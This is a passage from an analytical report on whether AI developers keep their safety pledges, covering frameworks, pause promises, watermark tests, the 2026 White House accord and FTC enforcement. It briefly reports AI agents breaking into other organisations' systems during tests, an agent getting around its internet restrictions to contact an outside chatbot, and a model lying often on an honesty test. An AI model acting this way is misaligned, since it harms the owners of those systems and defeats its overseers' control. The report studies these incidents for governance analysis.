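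Outsiders can easily confirm a senior appointment, but they learn little from it about how many chips or staff the new manager controls, or whether he can delay a release. The spokesperson's assurance is harder to confirm, and OpenAI had made a similar public show of support for Superalignment. TechCrunch also reports that the company declined to comment on its current approach to aligning artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks). A representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

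The preparedness team and the Superalignment team also had different jobs. The preparedness team's tests of models about to go on sale can show whether those models are dangerous now, but not how people could control a system too capable for them to supervise, which was the question OpenAI set itself in 2023. Money for these tests is safety spending, but it would not meet the 2023 promise as written.

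### Ethics staff who could advise but not decide

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) used decoupling theory to study the people whom technology companies hire to make their AI products fairer and safer. They spent about 40 hours at public talks and industry events in 2022 and interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning but had no ethics role.

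The interviewees mostly described their colleagues as friendly. Product teams said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff lacked the authority to demand changes and the money to make them. If a dataset turned out to be biased, somebody had to persuade a product manager to pay for a new one. Ali and colleagues identify three barriers:

- Product launches came first. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained the model, when a serious change would mean delay.
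- Companies rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that a harmful feature would lose the company more money than restricting it would, and never found any. Engineers who tried fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, a question that often had no clear answer.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships on which ethics staff relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

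A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. His attitude fits Meyer and Rowan's "logic of confidence and good faith", since he assumed others were doing their jobs and saw no reason to check.

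Ethics staff still changed some products. They had more success when a team involved them at the design stage. One interviewee rarely used the word "ethics" and instead offered to help people make a better product. But success depended on who happened to be on the team and how well they got on. People who pressed harder felt they were risking their careers. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day, without any protection.

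Ali and colleagues suggest that AI ethics is likely to have a means-ends gap because its results are hard to measure. Much of what they found looks more like a policy-practice gap. Their interviewees complained that nobody had given them the time, money or authority to carry out their company's ethics policy, and only rarely that the company had carried it out faithfully to no effect.

The study can't show how common these problems were. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. The smallest company in the sample had about 6,000 employees, so the sample excluded specialist developers such as OpenAI, which was much smaller at the time. One of the four researchers worked at Google, which could have helped the team understand the industry or made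 some interviewees more careful.

It also describes the industry around 2022, before AI developers published most of their safety pledges. Some companies had already begun to formalise their reviews. In 2023, Microsoft told the British government that it was setting up a process for its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, to test every generative AI product it classed as high-risk. Mandatory testing like this is close to what the interviewees wanted, although the description is Microsoft's own.

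Kahn's later report on Superalignment describes a team with advantages the interviewees lacked, including a chief scientist as its leader and a percentage that OpenAI had publicly announced. The team still had to ask executives for resources each quarter, and Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI share

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft says the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. Staff from both companies record the risks they have found and what they have done about them. The board had reviewed several advanced models by late 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft separately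 reviewed the safety of its own products afterwards.

Microsoft mentions no voting rule, separate budget or penalty for skipping a review in its account of these procedures. It also doesn't say what the board decided about GPT-4, so an outsider can't tell whether the board has ever delayed a release or demanded a change.

According to The New Yorker, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that the users did not know about the test. If this is right, Microsoft bypassed procedures that the board already had in place.

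Microsoft had spoken about its Indian tests earlier, when users complained in February 2023 about strange and hostile replies from Bing's new chatbot. A spokesperson said that "Sydney" was the former name of a chatbot that ran on "earlier models" and that Microsoft had first tested in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023). The spokesperson was answering questions about the chatbot's behaviour, not a claim about the board, and the statement doesn't rule out a test of GPT-4 two years later. A user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about rude replies from Sydney, so some kind of chatbot was probably reaching the public there at the time. The complaint doesn't show which model produced the replies.

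The episode came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that two former directors and a former member of the safety team testified on 7 May. TechCrunch describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in 2023. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Microsoft skipped a review.

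One missed review would be a breach rather than decoupling, which requires a lasting gap between commitment and practice. But it suggests how little the board could do when a member ignored it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss their own chief executive, but they had no such power over Microsoft. OpenAI was also badly placed to object because it developed its models on Microsoft's computers, a problem similar to the one Daugirdas worried about with UN staff who have to judge the governments that fund them.

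### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It later grew to more than 100 organisations, including universities, news organisations and campaign groups. Companies and charitable foundations fund it. The Partnership brings its members together and publishes guidance, for example on labelling AI-generated images and releasing powerful models. Companies can choose whether to follow this guidance.

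Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult campaigners systematically. This is one group's judgement, and Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership over banning facial recognition. The Partnership's guidance can still influence companies that want advice, but a company can ignore it and remain a partner, and the other partners have no vote that would force it to comply.

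The Frontier Model Forum is closer to an industry-run body. On 19 July 2023, Microsoft promised to join other leading developers in a forum on standards for testing AI (Microsoft, 2023). It kept that promise a week later by founding the Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. However, joining a forum commits a company to much less than agreeing to accept its decisions would.

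The member companies fund the Forum, which publishes technical advice and helps them exchange information. It can't inspect a member's models or stop a release. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors also announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. Unlike OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, this is a fixed sum that outsiders can compare with the grants the fund pays out.

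In 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. This is the closest the Forum has come to placing an obligation on its members, but the Forum has no inspectors to find out what a company has left out. Stronger penalties would also carry a legal risk because the members compete with one another. Antitrust law, which limited how far chemical companies could punish each other under Responsible Care, applies to AI companies too.

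## Which published safety pledges AI developers have kept, missed or rewritten

AI developers have mostly kept the safety pledges they could meet by publishing a document or joining a group. Some published late, and eight of the 20 companies that promised a safety framework by February 2025 hadn't produced one by the end of that year. Several of the largest developers have rewritten their promise to stop developing a model if they can't make it safe, which is the pledge that could hurt them most. Outsiders can test few of these pledges directly, so they usually have to judge a company by what it chooses to disclose.

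### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to look for dangerous capabilities in their models and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

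In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

On average, the companies met about 52 per cent of the 30 indicators (the figure ranges from 52 to 54 across versions of the paper). OpenAI met the most, with 25 (83 per cent), and Apple the fewest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Some of the other companies do little model development, so the commitments suited them less well. The table lists some of the indicators and how many of the 16 companies met each one.

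| Indicator | Companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reports what its model can do, because that helps to sell it. All 16 companies met the forum indicator by joining the same US government consortium. They did much worse on indicators that required resources or authority. To get credit for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to publish evidence that it gave the team adequate resources or the power to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection published such evidence. OpenAI did not, although it had promised a fifth of its computing power to work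 on controlling future AI systems.

A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. The second explanation is most plausible for model-weight security, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent for this commitment, but the average can't exceed 21 per cent with 11 companies at zero and none above two-thirds.

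The companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems, and eight of the 16 scored zero on that commitment. A company's silence is much better evidence of inaction here than on a promise it could keep privately, because outsiders can't claim a reward they don't know about.

A high score does not necessarily mean that a commitment made a difference. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, while noting that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also had no evidence of what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company that already tested its models and reported the results could score well without changing anything, just as a state can fully comply with a treaty that demands little.

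### Watermarks as a direct test

The White House signatories also promised robust ways to mark AI-generated audio and visual content. One way is a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. Anyone with a detector can test this promise by checking whether the mark survives an edit, without relying on the company's own claims.

Companies scored highest for disclosure on the watermarking commitment, with an average of 92 per cent. But half of them made no audio or visual models and got credit because they had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84 per cent. If the eight without them had scored zero on all four watermarking indicators, the average across all commitments would have been 6.7 percentage points lower (32 of 480 scores).

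Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested four watermarks from Google and Meta. They generated five outputs of each kind, made two ordinary edits to each, and ran the detectors.

| Watermark | Edits | Unedited outputs detected | Edited outputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Google's SynthID-Text) | Paraphrase, summary | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
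| Audio (Meta's AudioSeal) | Speed change, added noise | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images (Meta's PixelSeal) | Compression, added noise | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video (Meta's VideoSeal) | Speed change, added noise | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The numbers are small, and the researchers had to run the watermarks on openly available models because the companies' own products don't reveal detection scores. The results therefore show how durable these methods are, not whether any company uses them. The failures with text don't break the White House promise, which covered only audio and visual content. The audio result is more troubling because it points to a possible means-ends gap, in which a company could mark every clip it generates, as promised, and a small change in playback speed would still hide the mark.

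Even a much larger test might not show whether a company has kept its word, since the signatories promised "robust" marks without agreeing how much editing a mark must survive. Nemecek and colleagues warn that such promises encourage symbolic compliance, because a company can easily announce a watermark while withholding the technical details. Their results for images and video suggest that some of the technology is good enough to hold companies to a stricter standard.

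According to a revised version of the paper, the text watermark OpenAI introduced in 2026 applies only in the European Union or to users who opt in, and outsiders must apply to use the detector. European law requires providers to mark AI-generated content, so it is a more likely reason for the watermark than any voluntary pledge.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February, days before the deadline.

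The strictest clause appears in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, they also promised to assign sufficient resources to their internal governance, but they didn't specify an amount.

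Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Nvidia published its framework late, after METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had counted 11 frameworks. One of those 11 was a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI, which did not publish a fuller version until August. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, so the Seoul deadline required nothing new from it.

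The other eight had not kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no framework. IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Lack of money is a poor excuse, because writing a framework costs far less than training a model. A company that has stopped building the most capable models has a better excuse, because a framework would have little to cover.

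Some published frameworks omitted elements that the Seoul commitments called for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each framework contained as of December 2025. Comparing its lists company by company gives these totals.

| What the company had published | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 |
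| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. A company could set a risk threshold without naming a capability, so the second and third rows may be slightly too strict. They also show only whether a clause exists, not whether it is good.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most kept discretion over serious steps, such as a pause, by using phrases like "may consider".

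These scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Inexperience can't explain that difference, because at least one developer had already written each of the stronger commitments.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised, so a low score here is not itself evidence of decoupling. A company can easily keep a vague promise, although the vagueness makes it hard for anyone to tell whether it has done so.

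### Releases that tested the frameworks

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three model releases that, in her view, broke or evaded the developer's own rules. She writes for The Midas Project, which campaigns for stronger oversight of AI companies.

The clearest case is xAI. Its August 2025 framework required a system to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code, but the criterion, as METR quotes it, has no such exception. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

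Whether OpenAI kept to its Preparedness Framework depends on how one reads it. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cyber capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous", that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

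Google had promised new safety tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

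In each of these cases the developer wrote the rule, tested the model and decided whether the rule applied. Nobody else could settle the disagreement before the release. A company may interpret its own rule correctly, but it loses money if it decides the rule requires it to wait.

### How the promises to pause changed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous threshold. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The table compares clauses from their 2025 frameworks, as quoted by METR, with the conclusions the institute's reviewers reached in 2026.

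| Company | Clause in its 2025 framework | Reviewers' conclusion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of a model that needs stronger security until that security is in place | A unilateral pause has become something to consider, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Require safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold | Requirements can change according to what competitors do |
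| Google DeepMind | Accept the risk if safeguards are adequate, for example if security matches that of similar models | Pause commitments from earlier versions are effectively void |
| Meta | Stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk | Meta has retreated from its pause commitments |

The clauses differed in strength even in 2025. Meta plainly promised to stop. Google DeepMind had already made its clause depend partly on other developers, allowing itself weaker security if theirs was no better. OpenAI let its chief executive, or someone he chose, make the final decision and accept any remaining risk.

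Anthropic made the most visible change. In 2023 it wrote that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pause if those measures aren't ready. Semafor reported that month that the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

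Anthropic (2026) said it was revising its policy because it had learned about the policy's shortcomings, and that new measures would make its decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

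Karnofsky's reason for the change is that, under Anthropic's old policy, the people who tested a model could trigger a commercially disastrous pause at their own company. The harsher the consequence, the more they had to gain from finding nothing. Removing the consequence makes honest testing easier, but the results then oblige the company to do less. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let outsiders judge the tests. The new policy does move towards outside review, according to Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

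The argument about competitors has some force. If three companies have equally dangerous models and only one stops, anyone who wants to misuse a model can still use the other two companies' models. But all three can make this argument at once, and each will then wait for the others. This is the same free riding that keeps voluntary contributions low. Stelling and colleagues add that if companies measure their risk against one another's, they may lower their standards together.

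According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the retreat in July 2024. They argued that investors funding enormous training runs would not tolerate a policy that reduced their returns, so companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient.

People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky says that earlier versions of the policy left room for revision if other developers did not follow, but he accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled being told by Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the plain wording of the 2025 clause.

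Anthropic announced the change, published the new text and gave reasons. By the test used for the ferry inspectorate, openly revising a commitment before it falls due weakens it but does not decouple it from practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but argues that dropping them openly is better than quietly breaking them later. The change also fits Desai's finding that organisations sometimes avoid written policies to stay flexible.

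The Seoul commitments are harder for one company to rewrite because all the signatories agreed to them. Their strictest clause makes no exception for competition, so a company that now intends to keep developing a model above its own risk threshold if competitors do the same would break the clause by doing so. It could avoid an open breach by raising its threshold, since the commitments let each company set its own.

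Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to satisfy California's new law on safety frameworks, so its most detailed promises are not in the version it is legally bound to follow.

### The 2026 safety index and its critics

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, although another part of the document lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had both signed the Seoul commitments but still had no safety framework.

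One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute summarises the reviewers' view of the four companies' changes as a "moving goalpost". Reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that it was often unclear who had authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group.

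The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers build in their own safety controls.

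These objections weaken the grades most. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, not every reviewer graded every area, and the institute had to take companies' official reports as true. A panel with different views about catastrophic risk might well have given a B where this one gave a C. The objections weaken the finding about pause promises less, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Anthropic acknowledges its change, but for Google DeepMind and Meta the finding depends more on how the reviewers interpreted the documents.

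In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted the other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

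### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks, two of these companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* that it then suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

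OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that an agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

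At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These steps took time in a market where a few weeks matter, so they are better evidence of willingness to stop than any published framework. Incidents are the most likely trigger, since most stoppages came within weeks of one. Anthropic's case is especially informative because it paused some of its training six months after dropping its promise to pause.

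Written frameworks probably had some influence at OpenAI. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level for cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Its framework requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development, so staff who wanted to pause the work could cite that rule. However, the attack on Hugging Face had already given the company a strong reason to pause.

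The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have handled it privately. The voluntary accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed at the White House on 29 September came too late to explain any of these decisions.

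The 2026 pauses also differ from the ones companies had promised, which were meant for a model that was ready to earn money and had not yet harmed anyone. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it has a commercial reason to stop. The pauses weaken the claim that no company can afford to stop alone, at least for a few weeks. In September OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the company itself decides when to resume.

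## Who can enforce AI developers' pledges, and with what means

An AI developer that breaks a safety pledge in the United States risks immediate bad publicity, but a legal penalty only after a long investigation, if at all. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no penalty for a breach. Companies can face penalties under consumer protection law for misleading their customers, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The European Union can impose much larger fines, but it gained that power over developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

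### The White House accord

Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. In a summary by a law firm, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company agrees to four layers of control:

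- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

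The outside auditor is the most important addition. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to let outsiders test their models, but not to let anyone audit the companies' own controls.

The companies also promised to "empower" the internal team without specifying a budget, staff numbers or any authority over releases. Even the vaguer Seoul commitments included a promise of "sufficient resources" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The 2023 signatories had also promised to empower safety teams, but only two of 16 published evidence of doing so.

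Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* notes that it also states no consequence for a company that ignores it. A company's auditor reports to that company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

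Several large companies did not join the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. Both companies develop AI models.

The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is weaker: each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January. CNA's report names no auditor, but the deadline for hiring one was still four weeks away.

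### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The companies can choose their own auditors, and the accord does not define what makes an auditor independent. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, or assess controls it helped design. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties to a developer, use published criteria and have their own work reviewed. Her firm sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but both dangers are familiar from other industries.

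Accountants had professional standards for decades before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded by compulsory fees.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), measured how much such arrangements matter. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

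Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The new arrangements cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from changing the source of the auditors' fees. An auditor of AI controls also has no single number to measure. Still, the result gives good reason to worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit for their next contract.

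Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the choice of auditor. AB 1405 would originally have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow conflict-of-interest rules. SB 813 would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. According to Crowell & Moring, California adopted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. A developer covered by such a process would still choose and pay its auditor, but from a restricted pool.

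The professions are also developing their own standards. The American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC recently combined the usual audit of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

### How a public promise becomes enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, whether or not any law required them to make a promise. In a policy statement of 1983, it set out a test with three parts:

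1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who took the statement at face value were acting reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people chose to buy or how they used it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so it doesn't have to decide whether the company was disorganised or acting in bad faith. That is often the hardest part of judging a decoupled organisation.

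If one of the six signatories told customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor had checked its controls, when it had hired no auditor, the FTC would have a strong case, because the statement would be false and a hospital choosing an AI supplier could reasonably rely on it.

If the company hires no auditor and says nothing, the case would rest on the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of its text. The signatories wrote that, whether or not anyone required it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also wrote that they wanted to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The FTC could use that wording to argue that customers were meant to rely on the promise. The company could reply that it had sincerely planned to hire an auditor and needed more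 time.

The FTC has brought cases over security promises before. It accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely telling users that it protected their meetings with end-to-end encryption. Users had no practical way to check this, just as AI customers can't check a developer's safeguards. Zoom settled in 2020 without admitting the allegations. It agreed to run a security programme and let outsiders assess it every two years, but paid no fine.

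That outcome is typical, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and the company can then be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A case over a false promise about AI safety could also take seven years to get from the order to the fine.

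Deception law also lets a developer drop a promise openly. Customers can then no longer be misled by it, and the FTC has nothing to enforce from that point on. Vague promises are safer for the developer than precise ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to write "may consider" instead of "will".

The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company made no promise about it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test suits harm that has already happened, such as a break-in by a company's agents, better than a missing safeguard that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

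### The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's investigation of AI developers became public on 30 September, one day after the accord was signed (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The incidents behind it had been in the news since July, so the accord may not have prompted it.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November the agency had taken no formal action against either company.

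A company's marketing documents matter most in a deception case, because the FTC has to compare what the company told customers with what it did. The agency has also moved beyond its earlier inquiries, such as its September 2025 orders requiring seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their chatbots affected children. The FTC announced that work as a study under a power that does not require "a specific law enforcement purpose".

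The investigation also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse incidents. METR's records could help the FTC check the companies' accounts. A request for those records doesn't imply that METR did anything wrong, but other outside evaluators may become more cautious about what they write down if their work can expose them to legal demands.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for harm caused by their chatbots. In his view, records of the incidents showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, which makes it harder for developers to blame the systems.

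Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Infobae reports that the group has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Ferguson therefore has to investigate the same companies he is supposed to help keep ahead of foreign rivals. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling also gave the president more power to dismiss FTC commissioners who take a stricter view than he does.

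State governments don't depend on the president in this way, and they have their own laws against deceiving consumers. A coalition of state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight states sued the company on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

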